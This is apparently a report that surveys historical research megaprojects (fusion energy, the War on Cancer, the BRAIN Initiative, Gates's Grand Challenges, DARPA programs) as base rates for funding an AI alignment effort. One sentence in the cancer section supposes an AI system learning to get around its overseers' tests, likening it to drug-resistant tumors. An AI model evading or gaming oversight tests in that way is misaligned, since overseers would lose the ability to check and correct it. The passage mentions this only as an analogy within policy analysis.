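The project mostly met its stated goal. It beat the targets it had set by 1998, but it left out 8% of the "complete sequence" promised in 1990.

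The Human Genome Project finished two years early. NHGRI says most people put its cost close to the original $3 billion, although exact accounting across several countries is difficult. Few of the projects in Budzier's data finished both on time and on budget.

The sequence quickly became a standard research tool, as biologists had wanted. Progress toward better treatment for common diseases, the result the public most wanted, has been slow and partial.

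Without the project, a rough private sequence might have appeared a few years later, and scientists might have had to pay to use it. The public centers had agreed in 1996 to release new data within 24 hours, free to everyone. Celera shows that private investors were willing to pay for a human genome sequence by 1998, but DOE had provided the company's initial funding, and public money had helped develop the technology in the new machines.

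## Fusion energy

Since the early 1950s, physicists have been trying to generate electricity from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei that powers the sun. As of late 2026, there is still no fusion power plant. Hydrogen bombs had released fusion energy by 1952, so the doubts were always about controlling it. Like the genome project, fusion research has a number that tracks its progress, but that number rose enormously while the forecasts kept failing. This makes fusion a useful case for a funder deciding how much to trust a good progress measure.

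### What a reactor has to do

Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, as fuel. When their nuclei fuse, they form a helium nucleus and a fast neutron. The nuclei repel each other because both carry a positive charge, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed. Reaching that speed requires heating the fuel to around 100 million degrees Celsius, which also strips electrons from the atoms and turns the fuel into a plasma. Plasma that touches a wall cools down and damages the wall, so most machines hold it in place with magnetic fields, often in a ring-shaped device called a tokamak. Others squeeze a small pellet of fuel, usually with lasers, so quickly that it fuses before it can fly apart.

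Three quantities matter most: the plasma's density *n*, its temperature *T*, and its energy confinement time *τ*, which is the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which it escapes. Multiplying them gives the triple product, *nTτ*. Doubling the density makes fusion four times as frequent, and near the temperatures that reactors aim for, doubling the temperature does roughly the same. Fusion power therefore grows as *n*²*T*². The heat in the plasma grows as *nT*, so it escapes at a rate proportional to *nT*/*τ*. Dividing the power produced by the power lost gives

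*n*²*T*² ÷ (*nT*/*τ*) = *nTτ*.

A plasma with a high enough triple product can keep itself hot. The British engineer John Lawson worked out the underlying conditions in 1955 (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021, *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*). Below about 50 million degrees, even perfect confinement wouldn't be enough, because the plasma would radiate more energy than its reactions put back into it.

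The other common measure is energy gain, or Q, which is energy out divided by energy in. People use the term for several ratios. Scientific gain is the fusion power divided by the heating power that reaches the plasma (or, in laser fusion, the target). A scientific gain of 1 is called breakeven, but a power plant at that level would consume far more electricity than it made.

Suppose a plant's heaters use 100 megawatts (MW) of electricity to deliver 50 MW of heat to the plasma. All of that heat leaves the plasma along with the fusion energy, and the turbines turn 40% of the total into electricity.

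| Scientific gain | Fusion power | Total heat | Electricity made | Electricity left after heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 MW | 100 MW | 40 MW | −60 MW |
| 4 | 200 MW | 250 MW | 100 MW | 0 |
| 20 | 1,000 MW | 1,050 MW | 420 MW | 320 MW |

A real plant would also have to run its magnets, pumps and cooling. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical fusion power will probably require a scientific gain of at least 20 with magnets and at least 100 with lasers. Lasers have a higher threshold because they waste more electricity. If they were 10% efficient, the plant in the example would need a gain of 24 just to power them.

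A fusion plant that produces plenty of surplus electricity could still break down too often or cost too much to build. Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain as one of three equally important requirements, along with economics and social acceptance.

### Seventy-five years of forecasts

The early optimism about fusion was reasonable. The first nuclear reactor had come four years after the discovery of fission, and the hydrogen bomb took less than three years to develop, according to IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024). In 1951 the American physicist Lyman Spitzer planned a series of three machines. He expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible. If it was, he expected the third machine to be running within a decade as a prototype power reactor at 100 million degrees. The third machine reached only 1 million degrees. Spitzer had assumed that the particles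 in a plasma would move independently, but the plasma was turbulent and the particles escaped far faster than his theory predicted.

In February 1968 the engineer David Rose forecast that full-scale development of fusion could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that, or between about 1993 and 2003. Half a century later, when Temming revisited the forecast in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*, optimists expected the first plants no sooner than 2040.

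The US government's 1976 plan for magnetic fusion was more careful, because its forecast depended on which of five levels of funding the program received. The plan expected a demonstration plant to be running by 1990 if the program received as much funding as researchers could usefully absorb. The dates for the next three levels were 1993, 1998 and 2005. The planners warned that at the lowest level, a practical reactor might never be built.

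The plasma physicist Peter Turchi has heard promises of fusion reactors throughout his 60 years in the field. He recalls that the reactor was said to be 10 years away when the research was 10 years old, 20 years away when it was 20, and 30 years away when it was 30. In his letter *Fusion power's future* (Turchi, 2022), he thought a commercial reactor could be more than 50 years away. Under a simple formula for learning from repeated failure, the estimated wait also grows with a program's age.

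The forecasts that include dates fit Turchi's pattern only loosely. The most recent is from Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, who expects a commercial reactor around mid-century, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026).

| Year | Age of US program | What the forecast was for | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
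| 1951 | 0 years | Spitzer's prototype reactor | About 10 years |
| 1968 | 17 years | Rose's fusion power on the grid | 25–35 years |
| 1976 | 25 years | US demonstration plant, if funded | 14–29 years |
| 2018 | 67 years | First plants on the grid | At least 22 years |
| 2026 | 75 years | Cowley's commercial reactor | About 25 years |

The forecasts after Spitzer's stay at about a generation, which is closer to the old joke that fusion is 30 years away and always will be. Turchi's version draws on many more briefings than these five, but it relies on his memory. In both versions, the expected wait has not shortened despite decades of work.

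The schedule of ITER, the largest tokamak ever attempted, has also slipped repeatedly. The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building it in southern France to produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating power put into the plasma, though it will not generate electricity. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected the first plasma in 2016. Managers postponed it to 2019 in the 2010 schedule, to 2025 in the 2016 schedule, and to 2034 in the 2024 schedule. Each of the four dates was nine or ten years away when it was set. The 2034 date is for a more complete machine, so the last delay is less serious than it looks. But the experiments with deuterium and tritium, the project's main purpose, also slipped from 2035 to 2039.

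### The progress behind the missed dates

The researchers did make some progress. Wurzel and Hsu collected published measurements of density, temperature and confinement time from the field's whole history, and plotted the record triple product for each kind of machine by year.

The big jump came in 1968, when Soviet researchers announced that their tokamaks had reached 10 million degrees, with confinement times of up to 20 milliseconds. Spitzer's third machine had managed 1 million degrees and 1 millisecond, so at equal density the tokamaks had a triple product up to 200 times as high. Most outsiders assumed the Soviets had measured badly, but British scientists went to check with a new laser thermometer and confirmed the result in 1969.

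Other countries then rushed to build tokamaks, and by the mid-1990s the best machines had raised the triple product by a further factor of thousands, to within a factor of ten of what a power plant would need. The tokamak record has hardly risen since, because the next step requires a much larger machine or much stronger magnets, and nobody has yet finished such a machine. The highest scientific gain in a magnetic machine is still about 0.67, which the Joint European Torus (JET) in England reached in 1997.

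A rising triple product is weaker evidence of progress than the genome project's weekly counts of finished DNA, which measured the goal itself. The triple product measures only the state of the plasma, so it doesn't show whether the reactor walls will survive or what the electricity will cost. It also doesn't determine the gain exactly. In August 2021 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, set a record for gain in laser fusion without setting one for the triple product.

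NIF is also the best example of a fusion program that missed its deadline and succeeded later. The US government built it mainly for nuclear weapons research, and its scientists aimed to achieve ignition, in which the fuel's own reactions take over the heating, by the end of September 2012. Their simulations had suggested they would succeed, but the fuel capsules didn't compress evenly enough, and the best shots released less than 1% of the energy the lasers delivered.

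Scientists at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) kept adjusting the fuel capsules and laser pulses. On December 5, 2022, the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules, a scientific gain of about 1.5. A shot in April 2025 had a gain of more than 4. A funder would have scored NIF as a clear failure in 2013 but as a success ten years later.

The 2022 shot still fell far short of what a power plant would need. TechSpot puts the electricity the lasers consumed at about 422 megajoules, while other accounts give about 300. On either figure, the fusion energy was around 1% of the electricity used.

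### Too little money, or too hard a problem?

Many fusion researchers blame the delays on funding. Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research center, argues in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that governments funded the work at a "sub-critical level" for much of that time. He points out that funding rose sharply during the 1970s energy crisis and declined after oil prices fell. In his account, the field then stagnated for 20 years because nobody was investing enough to solve all the problems, not because the physics was impossible.

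The budgets support part of this. IFP reports that annual US funding rose from just under $24 million in 1967 to $316 million in 1977, during a general boom in federal energy research. By the 1990s, inflation-adjusted funding had fallen below even the lowest scenario in the 1976 plan. The cuts led the government to shut down a magnetic fusion machine in California, finished in 1986 at a cost of about $370 million, before anyone had run an experiment on it.

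The lack of a fusion reactor by 2005 doesn't show that the 1976 planners were wrong, though critics often say it does. The planners never promised a reactor by then regardless of funding. They warned that there might never be one at roughly the funding that fusion went on to receive, and there still isn't one. Supporters of fusion often go further and cite the 1976 scenarios as proof that more money would have produced a reactor.

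But the scenarios can't show that more money would have produced a reactor by 1990 or 2005, because nobody tried spending that much. The planners who drew them up were running the program and wanted it to grow. They also made their estimates before the large tokamaks had run, when the theory of how plasma loses heat was still poor. IFP notes that no one really knew why tokamaks worked so well, and that engineers relied on rules of thumb about how performance improved with size. Fifty years without a reactor is consistent with what the planners would have expected on a low budget, but also with fusion being much harder than they believed.

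Machines that received their funding are a better test of whether money was what held fusion back. Robert Hirsch, who took over the US program in 1972, wanted breakeven (a gain of 1) within ten years and planned a large tokamak at Princeton to achieve it. Europe designed JET for the same purpose. Governments paid for both machines and both ran for years, but Princeton's peaked at a gain of about 0.3 and JET at 0.67. NIF missed its 2012 target even though its lasers were finished and working. ITER's members have committed more than €20 billion, yet in 2022 its engineers had to start repairing badly shaped joints and cracked cooling pipes in major components. Spitzer's failure in the 1950s is also hard to blame on a lack of money, since US fusion funding rose from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958.

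Underestimated difficulty therefore explains the early failures and the disappointing results of the finished machines. Lack of money better explains the long gap after the 1990s, when researchers had a fairly clear idea of the next machine but couldn't build it. The two causes also made each other worse. Turchi compares fusion with electric rocket engines, which had the same 30-year joke made about them and now propel hundreds of spacecraft. Engineers could test those engines quickly and often, whereas a useful fusion experiment is so large and expensive that a team may get only one try in a decade or more, so every surprise in the physics adds years of delay.

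The underfunding argument offers funders only limited reassurance, because one common reason long programs fail is that sponsors lose interest, as fusion's do when oil gets cheap. Four of the five wartime atomic programs are examples. To get the overall chance of success, an estimate of the chance "if fully funded" has to be multiplied by the chance of full funding.

Fusion startups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to TechSpot. This private investment is a partial test of whether money was the main obstacle. If it was, the next ten years should go much better than the last thirty.

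### Where things stand in late 2026

In July, World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that ITER's assembly was almost six months ahead of its revised schedule, which is encouraging but small compared with a delay of 18 years. On November 25 and 26, engineers lowered the seventh of the tokamak's nine sections into place, with less than 5 centimeters to spare on each side (Voltgrid News, *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026). The last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027.

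The strongest private contender is Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of MIT in 2018. It has raised $4 billion, about 30% of all the capital in the industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Its test tokamak, SPARC, uses much stronger magnets than older machines of its size, and the company predicts a gain above 10. Wurzel and Hsu list SPARC's formal mission as a gain of only 2, which is the fairer test of its success.

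Commonwealth Fusion Systems originally planned to have SPARC running in 2025. In August 2026 its chief executive described the machine as about 80% complete (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). Later that month, Shankland (2026) wrote on the company's own site, in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, that operation would start "in coming months". The first runs will only produce a plasma, and breakeven will come later if all goes well. The post gives decent evidence that the magnets, the biggest technical worry, are no longer a concern, since the company has tested 13 of the main ones and they performed almost identically. The company plans to connect its first power plant to the grid in the early 2030s.

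Helion Energy made the boldest promise, to have a 50 MW plant producing electricity for Microsoft by 2028. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the company removed that forecast from its website in 2026. Helion now says on the site that the plant will "begin initial operations" in 2028, without defining the phrase, and a Helion executive told a conference that there was no chance of full power that year. The new target is full power by the end of 2030, according to Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America’s Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026).

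Helion has also rebaselined the goal for its current prototype, Polaris. The company once said that Polaris might produce net electricity, meaning more than it consumes, as early as 2024. The goal is now to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while consuming far more than it produced. Helion says it made the change because "net electricity" was poorly defined and caused confusion, but an energy analyst told Neuhauser that the two goals are "pretty different things".

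Helion's design recovers electricity directly from the expanding plasma instead of boiling water to drive turbines. Wurzel and Hsu confirm that reusing energy this way lowers the gain a plant needs, but critics doubt that Helion's plasma can do what the company assumes. In a 2026 paper, the French physicist Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. He told Neuhauser that the company's assumptions seem wrong "by orders of magnitude", though he admits to being a pessimist about fusion electricity in general. The German physicist Karl Lackner found that another assumption, that the fuel nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them, probably won't hold in a power plant. Helion replies that its machines recover energy far more efficiently than older ones did, and can do so before the nuclei cool.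 Outsiders can't easily check, because Helion publishes much less about its research than its competitors do.

Physicists at the public laboratories are more optimistic than Nicolas but expect fusion power later than the companies do. Cowley is confident that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s, but he expects such plants to need about ten years of testing before anyone builds a commercial one. ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, thinks experimental machines will produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but perhaps in bursts of no more than 20 seconds, which would be useless to a utility. Engineers also have to find materials that can survive the heat and radiation for years. Tritium is so rare that plants will have to make their own, which researchers have so far done only in the laboratory.

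### Scoring the case

Fusion research has not reached its stated goal of a working power reactor. It could still succeed, so whether it counts as a failure depends on the time allowed. A funder who needed a reactor within 70 years of 1951 would count it as one. The National Ignition Facility did reach its narrower goal of ignition.

Fusion projects have consistently run late and over budget. NIF was ten years late. ITER's estimated cost has grown from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion, and it will start at least 18 years later than its members first agreed.

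Fusion research has not supplied any of the cheap, clean electricity that people wanted from it. It did create most of modern plasma physics, and NIF provides data for maintaining nuclear weapons, but the public did not pay for fusion reactors to get either.

Government fusion programs missed every deadline for a power plant, but today's fusion companies would have had very little to build on without them. SPARC is a tokamak, and its designers rely on decades of results from public machines. If one of these companies succeeds, much of the credit will belong to that public research.

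## The War on Cancer and the BRAIN Initiative

Fusion researchers knew which reaction they wanted and roughly how hot the fuel had to be, but when the United States began its War on Cancer in 1971, nobody could explain what makes a normal cell cancerous. The BRAIN Initiative and the Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges in Global Health also took on problems that scientists only partly understood. These three programs are worth a funder's close attention because the theory behind an alignment moonshot may be just as incomplete.

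### A cure by 1976

The philanthropist Mary Lasker did more than anyone to start the War on Cancer. After the Second World War, she had asked the government for a Manhattan Project against cancer but didn't get one. An undated memo in her papers, *Need for a Commission on the Conquest of Cancer*, argues that the country mastered the atom and reached the Moon because it set a goal and paid for it, and that the same approach would work against cancer. Yet the memo concedes that drugs worked against only "4 or 5 minor forms" of cancer and gave temporary remissions in the forms that killed the most people.

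In the summer of 1970, both houses of Congress unanimously adopted a resolution calling for the conquest of cancer by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. Rettig (1977) points out in *Cancer Crusade* that no one in Congress, the National Cancer Institute (NCI) or the American Cancer Society called this preposterous. A panel of doctors, scientists and business leaders then proposed raising NCI's yearly budget from $230 million to between $800 million and $1 billion by 1976. The panel's staff director, an engineer from the government's nuclear reactor program, gave the head of NCI a ten-volume reactor plan to study.

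Some scientists rejected the comparison with Apollo. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher whom Lasker's memo had proposed for the commission, said the cancer effort was like trying to reach the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity, according to an article on the history site Bunk.

The 1976 deadline came from Congress and the campaigners. President Nixon was more careful. In *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*, Nixon (1971) asked for managers with "the cure of cancer" as their one goal, but warned of a wait of "unknown and possibly anguishing duration". He also set no date when he signed the National Cancer Act that December. It's therefore fairer to judge the program mainly on whether it found a cure, rather than whether it met the deadline.

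### The search for a human cancer virus

One reason for optimism was the theory that viruses cause cancer. In 1911 Peyton Rous had reported passing a tumor from chicken to chicken with an extract filtered to remove bacteria. By 1971 Nixon could cite more than 110 viruses that caused cancer in animals. If viruses also caused most human cancers, a vaccine might prevent them. The polio vaccine had recently arrived much sooner than most experts expected.

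NCI had started a virus program in 1964, and the 1971 Act gave it far more money and authority. In an interview with the Cancer History Project, the historian Robin Scheffler says the program's managers borrowed methods from NASA and the Defense Department. They prepared for every stage at once, from discovering a virus to mass-producing a vaccine, much as General Groves had built plutonium plants before the research was finished. But Groves had two national reports concluding that a bomb was feasible. Scheffler searched medical journals and congressional testimony for the discovery that had persuaded people that human cancer viruses existed, and couldn't find one.

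In fiscal year 1973, the National Cancer Institute spent $42 million on 131 virus contracts, according to documents at the Cancer History Project. A contract lets the agency direct the research, whereas a grant lets researchers follow their own plan. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* describes a 1974 review that supported continuing the Virus Cancer Program (VCP) but called for drastic changes to its administration and funding.

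*Evidences Suggesting Involvement of Viruses in Oral Squamous Cell Carcinoma* acknowledges that the program failed to identify a human cancer virus but taught researchers a great deal about how cancer works. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues reported that the cancer-causing gene in Rous's chicken virus had a close relative in healthy cells. This suggested that a cell's own genes could make it cancerous without a virus. Other researchers soon found more of these genes, which biologists call oncogenes once they become harmful.

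Researchers did later find human cancer viruses. In 1980 they reported one that causes a rare leukemia, and by 1983 they had found two strains of human papillomavirus (HPV) in cervical cancers, according to *Viral oncogenesis in cancer*. Viruses play a part in about 12% of human cancers (*mRNA vaccine in cancer therapy*), so the theory was right about a minority of cases.

NCI's advisers nearly dismissed one of the best results. Scheffler recounts a 1978 meeting where Baruch Blumberg, who had discovered the hepatitis B virus, argued for a vaccine because the virus seemed to cause liver cancer. David Baltimore replied that even preventing every case of liver cancer in Africa wouldn't fulfill their mandate to deal with cancer at home. A hepatitis B vaccine came into use in 1982, and Scheffler considers it one of the most valuable measures anyone has taken against cancer.

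### Many diseases that adapt

Rettig counted nearly 100 varieties of cancer, classified by organ and cell type. Doctors may cure one without learning how to cure another, so "a cure for cancer" was never a single goal like building an atomic bomb.

Tumors also evolve. Their cells mutate as they divide, and a drug that kills most of them leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose a tumor has 10 billion cells, and one in 10 million can survive a drug. Treatment leaves 1,000 cells, too few for any scan to detect, and the patient seems to have recovered. If the survivors double every month, the tumor is back to its old size in just under two years, and the drug no longer works. This explains many of the temporary remissions in Lasker's memo.

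Doctors can respond by giving two drugs at once. If one cell in 10 million resists each drug, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one cell in 100 trillion resists both. The chance that the tumor contains any such cells is then about 1 in 10,000. Drug combinations produced high remission rates in advanced Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system. But the two kinds of resistance are often not independent, because one mutation can protect a cell from several drugs, for example by helping it pump them out.

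A problem that adapts to each solution is harder than one like uranium enrichment, where the material's properties stayed the same as physicists worked on it. An AI system that learned to get around its overseers' tests would also adapt in this way.

### What happened to the death rate

About 330,000 Americans died of cancer in 1970. The American Cancer Society (2026) expects about 626,000 deaths in 2026, but the population is now much larger and older. Statisticians therefore use an age-adjusted rate, which shows how many people would die per 100,000 if the population's mix of ages stayed the same.

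That rate was about 199 in 1970 and kept rising for two decades after the Act, peaking at about 215 in 1991. By 2023 it had fallen 34% from the peak, to about 142, which is 29% below the 1970 level. The official target for 2030 is 122.7, according to the National Cancer Institute. Reaching it would require a decline of 2.1% a year from 2023. However, The ASCO Post reports that the decline slowed to 1.5% a year between 2018 and 2022. At that pace, the 2030 rate would be about 128.

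*Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) estimates that the decline in cancer death rates has averted 4.8 million deaths since 1991, largely through less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Counting from 1991 makes the total larger because the death rate peaked that year. Smoking had helped cause that peak, so much of the improvement came from a fall in cancers caused by smoking.

Another study, reported by ScienceAlert, estimated that the country avoided almost 6 million deaths from five common cancers between 1975 and 2020. The researchers credited about 80% of this to prevention and screening and 20% to treatment. Reduced smoking accounted for around 3.4 million avoided lung cancer deaths, more than half of the total. For breast cancer, however, treatment accounted for about three-quarters of the deaths avoided.

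These figures make it hard to give the War on Cancer most of the credit. By 1971, doctors already knew that cigarettes cause lung cancer and had the Pap test for cervical cancer. The program may still have helped to spread this knowledge.

Childhood cancer is a better test of treatment, because young children don't smoke. The National Cancer Institute's *SEER Cancer Statistics Review 1975-2018* gives a death rate for children under five of 11.1 per 100,000 in 1950, 3.8 in 1984 and 1.9 in 2018. This is a large improvement, but the rate fell faster in the first period, most of which came before the Act. Before chemotherapy, half of children with acute leukemia died within four months. By the time Rettig was writing, half survived for three years at many clinics. More money probably helped sustain progress, but these figures don't show that progress sped up.

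Supporters often prefer to cite survival rates. Seven in ten patients now live at least five years after diagnosis, up from half in the mid-1970s, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some of that gain is real, but survival rates can rise even if nobody lives longer. Suppose a man is diagnosed with cancer at 67, after symptoms appear, and dies of it at 70. If a scan had found the same tumor at 64 and he had still died at 70, he would count as a five-year survivor.

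Screening can also lead doctors to diagnose cancer in people who don't have it. In The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective*, the epidemiologist Otis Brawley describes a national breast screening project that began in 1972. A pathologist later reviewed 506 of the smallest growths it found and judged that 66 weren't cancer. Almost all of those 66 women had already been treated, usually with a radical mastectomy. Such mistakes raise survival rates because people who never had cancer are counted as surviving it.

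### The BRAIN Initiative

President Obama made a more modest promise when he launched the BRAIN Initiative (Brain Research Through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies) in 2013. Its main goal was to build tools that would show how brain cells work together in circuits. Obama hoped this would eventually lead to treatments for conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and epilepsy, but he set no deadline for a cure.

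Most of the tools the BRAIN Initiative sought now exist. Researchers can now record from far more neurons at once than they could in 2013, and can switch chosen types of cell on or off in animals. In 2023, teams with BRAIN funding published an atlas of the whole mouse brain that sorts its cells into more than 5,000 types, and a first draft of a human brain atlas with more than 3,000 types. The program has also helped pay for connectomes, which map the connections between neurons.

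An atlas lists the brain's parts, but scientists still have no theory of how those parts produce a memory or a decision. The program's first decade supplied instruments and data for developing one, but the program hasn't led to a cure for any major brain disease. The Society for Neuroscience, which lobbies for more funding, told Congress that the next large projects would address "current barriers in knowledge and technology" about the human brain.

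Congress has not funded the BRAIN Initiative reliably. The budget peaked at $680 million in 2023, according to The Transmitter, then fell to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025. It rose to $429 million for 2026 (Society for Neuroscience, 2026).

These swings had little to do with scientific results. Part of the money came from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set a different amount for each year in advance. For 2025, Congress cut the relevant account to the level in that law, which took $280 million from brain research and precision medicine (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Act provided BRAIN with $91 million in 2025 and $195 million in 2026, the last year of that funding. Supporters asked Congress for $468 million for 2027, all of which would have to come from ordinary funding.

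### The Gates Foundation's grand challenges

In 2003 Bill Gates announced $200 million for research on the hardest problems in global health, such as making vaccines that don't need refrigeration. His foundation received about 1,600 proposals and funded 43 of them with five-year grants totaling $450 million (Deccan Herald). The case is useful because it was a small group of projects with the same sponsor and starting point, and the sponsor was frank about the results.

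After five years, Gates gave Grand Challenges in Global Health an A for drawing attention to the problems. But he had expected some projects to be saving lives by then, and thought that would take about ten more years (KFF Health News' *New York Times Reports On Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges In Global Health*). In 2010 the foundation moved to smaller grants. Its global health director said of the earliest days, "honestly I don't know if we knew what we were doing" (Mungcal (2010), in *Gates Foundation Changes Strategy for Global Health Research*).

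At the ten-year review in 2014, Gates called himself and the foundation naive four times. The foundation had by then spent $1 billion on the original program and its successors, and none of the projects had contributed significantly to saving lives, according to The Daily Herald's *After 10 years, few payoffs from Bill Gates’ ‘Grand Challenges’*.

None of the 43 original grants succeeded. If each project had independently had a 10% chance of saving many lives within ten years, the chance that all 43 would fail would have been 0.9⁴³, or about 1%. With a 5% chance each, it would have been 11%, and with a 2% chance, 42%. So each project's chance of success over ten years was probably below 10%, even though the foundation had picked the most promising 3% of proposals.

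However, ten years is a short time in medicine. One of the original grants went to a team that infects mosquitoes with Wolbachia, a bacterium that makes them much worse at spreading dengue. In a large randomized trial in Indonesia, this reduced dengue cases by 77%, but the results were published in 2021, too late for a 2014 review to count them.

### Paying for understanding

The best argument for these programs is that they produce the knowledge later successes need. In *Moonshot Science*, Casadevall and Fang (2016) accepted that a moonshot needs enough basic science for people to concentrate on engineering, and that cancer research still had large gaps, but they supported a new cancer moonshot because intensive research has often brought unexpected benefits. Frank Rauscher, who ran NCI from 1972 to 1976, said in a statement from the Cancer History Project that the discovery of oncogenes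 might be one of the program's most important legacies.

Rauscher was judging his own program, but imatinib supports his view. US regulators approved the drug in 2001, and it blocks the protein that drives one type of leukemia. That protein comes from a damaged version of a gene that researchers first found through a mouse leukemia virus. The search for cancer viruses contributed to a highly effective cancer drug, 30 years after the Act and by a route its planners hadn't expected.

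The Act's critics could claim this as a victory. Many had wanted scientists to follow their own curiosity, and Rettig quotes a 1945 medical committee's warning that "discovery cannot be achieved by directive." But voters and politicians cared more about diseases than about fields such as microbiology. Without the promise of a cure, Congress would probably have paid for much less basic research.

This is a good reason to fund research on poorly understood problems, but it doesn't make a solution by a given date any more likely. It is also a weaker reason when time is short. Cancer patients in 2001 could still benefit from work done in the 1970s, whereas a safety method that arrives decades after the AI systems it was meant for could be too late.

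### Scoring the three programs

| | War on Cancer | BRAIN Initiative | Grand Challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Not reached: no general cure | Mostly reached for tools, not for understanding circuits | Mostly not reached by 2014 |
| Date and budget | Missed 1976, with roughly the budget requested | No date for a cure; budget fell by half from 2023 to 2025 | Years later than Gates expected, at over twice the first pledge |
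| Result people wanted | Partial and slow | No cure for a major brain disease | None by 2014, at least one promising result since |

Scheffler says the National Cancer Institute's funding roughly quadrupled within a few years, close to what the panel had asked for, so a lack of money can't explain the cancer program's missed deadline.

What would have happened without these programs is much less clear. Smoking would probably have declined without the War on Cancer, but researchers might have taken considerably longer to discover oncogenes. Private institutes were mapping brain cells before 2013, but they would have struggled to fund whole-brain atlases as quickly. The Gates Foundation chose projects that other funders were likely to reject, so some of them, including the successful ones, might never have started without its money.

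## DARPA's portfolio of programs

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded risky research for the US military since 1958. A list of every program it started in a given year includes programs that almost nobody has heard of. A success rate based on that list would therefore suffer much less from survivorship bias than one based on projects like the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project, which are famous largely because they worked.

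### How the agency works

DARPA has no laboratories of its own and pays companies and universities to do the research. Its program managers usually stay for three to five years and have wide discretion over what to fund. *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* (Cheney and Van Atta, 2019) describes how a manager typically learns what the military needs and what researchers think is possible, then designs a program of several projects with ambitious technical goals, a deadline and a budget. The manager's office director and the agency's director have to approve it. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote a list of questions for managers to answer first, including what is new about the approach, why it should succeed, and what mid-term and final "exams" would show whether it had.

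DARPA's stealth aircraft program grew out of a Pentagon official's suggestion in 1974 for a combat plane that radar could barely detect. DARPA asked aircraft companies for ideas, and most offered only slight improvements. It paid for a few small studies, and Lockheed, which it hadn't invited, asked to take part without payment. By the summer of 1975 only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director, refused to build a full-scale prototype without the Air Force's support. The Air Force agreed on condition that the money didn't come from its existing programs. The prototype program ran from 1976 to 1978 and led to the F-117A, the first of a new generation of aircraft.

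DARPA therefore spends little on an idea until it looks promising, and it is willing to end programs that do badly. Richardson, Larriva and Tennyson write in *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001) that DARPA often prefers "a large, spectacular failure to a mundane success." Program managers' short terms bring in new ideas, but managers often had 10 to 15 programs or projects each, and companies complained that a new manager cared more about starting a program than about finishing a predecessor's.

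### An audit that couldn't produce a success rate

DARPA programs can succeed in two ways. They can complete their planned research, and their technology can "transition" to military users, such as troops or the offices that develop and buy weapons.

GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) looked at 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. GAO concluded that DARPA had some success with transitions, but GAO couldn't report a reliable rate because DARPA defined and assessed transitions inconsistently. For example, DARPA counted a program to stop algae and barnacles from growing on ships as a transition because the work had gone on to further development. According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), GAO counted it as a failure because the funding had ended.

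Even a reliable rate would have left out the programs that DARPA canceled partway through, since GAO looked only at completed ones.

GAO also studied ten of the programs, chosen at random, and identified four factors that helped a technology transition. The two it considered most important were generally visible when a program began: military or commercial demand for the technology, and a link to an area in which DARPA had a lasting interest. The other two, which appeared later, were working closely with potential adopters and achieving clearly defined technical goals, according to Defense One's *GAO*.

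Ten programs are far too few to estimate a transition rate, though they are enough to suggest causes. If six of the ten had transitioned, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 30% to more than 80%. Reclassifying a single disputed case, such as the barnacle program, would also change the observed rate by ten percentage points.

GAO recommended that DARPA regularly assess its transition plans, train its managers better and share more of its technical data. The Defense Department rejected the recommendations, and GAO eventually closed all three as not implemented. GAO noted that DARPA treats transition as a secondary priority and focuses on creating radically new technology. That is a reasonable choice for DARPA, but it makes its record much harder to use as a base rate.

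### Every program from one year

The best count comes from Richardson and colleagues at the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, who worked under a DARPA contract. They used budget records and other documents to identify 18 programs that began in or around fiscal year 1991, then followed each for about ten years. They counted a program as having transitioned if its technology entered a military system in use or a major one in development. They had expected about 25% of the programs to transition, based on earlier DARPA figures, but 67% did.

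| Type of program | Started | Transitioned | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (getting a technology into military systems quickly) | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Consortia (costs shared with industry) | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| All others | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 67% |

This is surprisingly high for an agency meant to take big risks. A later GAO review of the Rapid Innovation Program, a Defense Department scheme for technologies already close to military use, found that half of 44 completed projects had transitioned.

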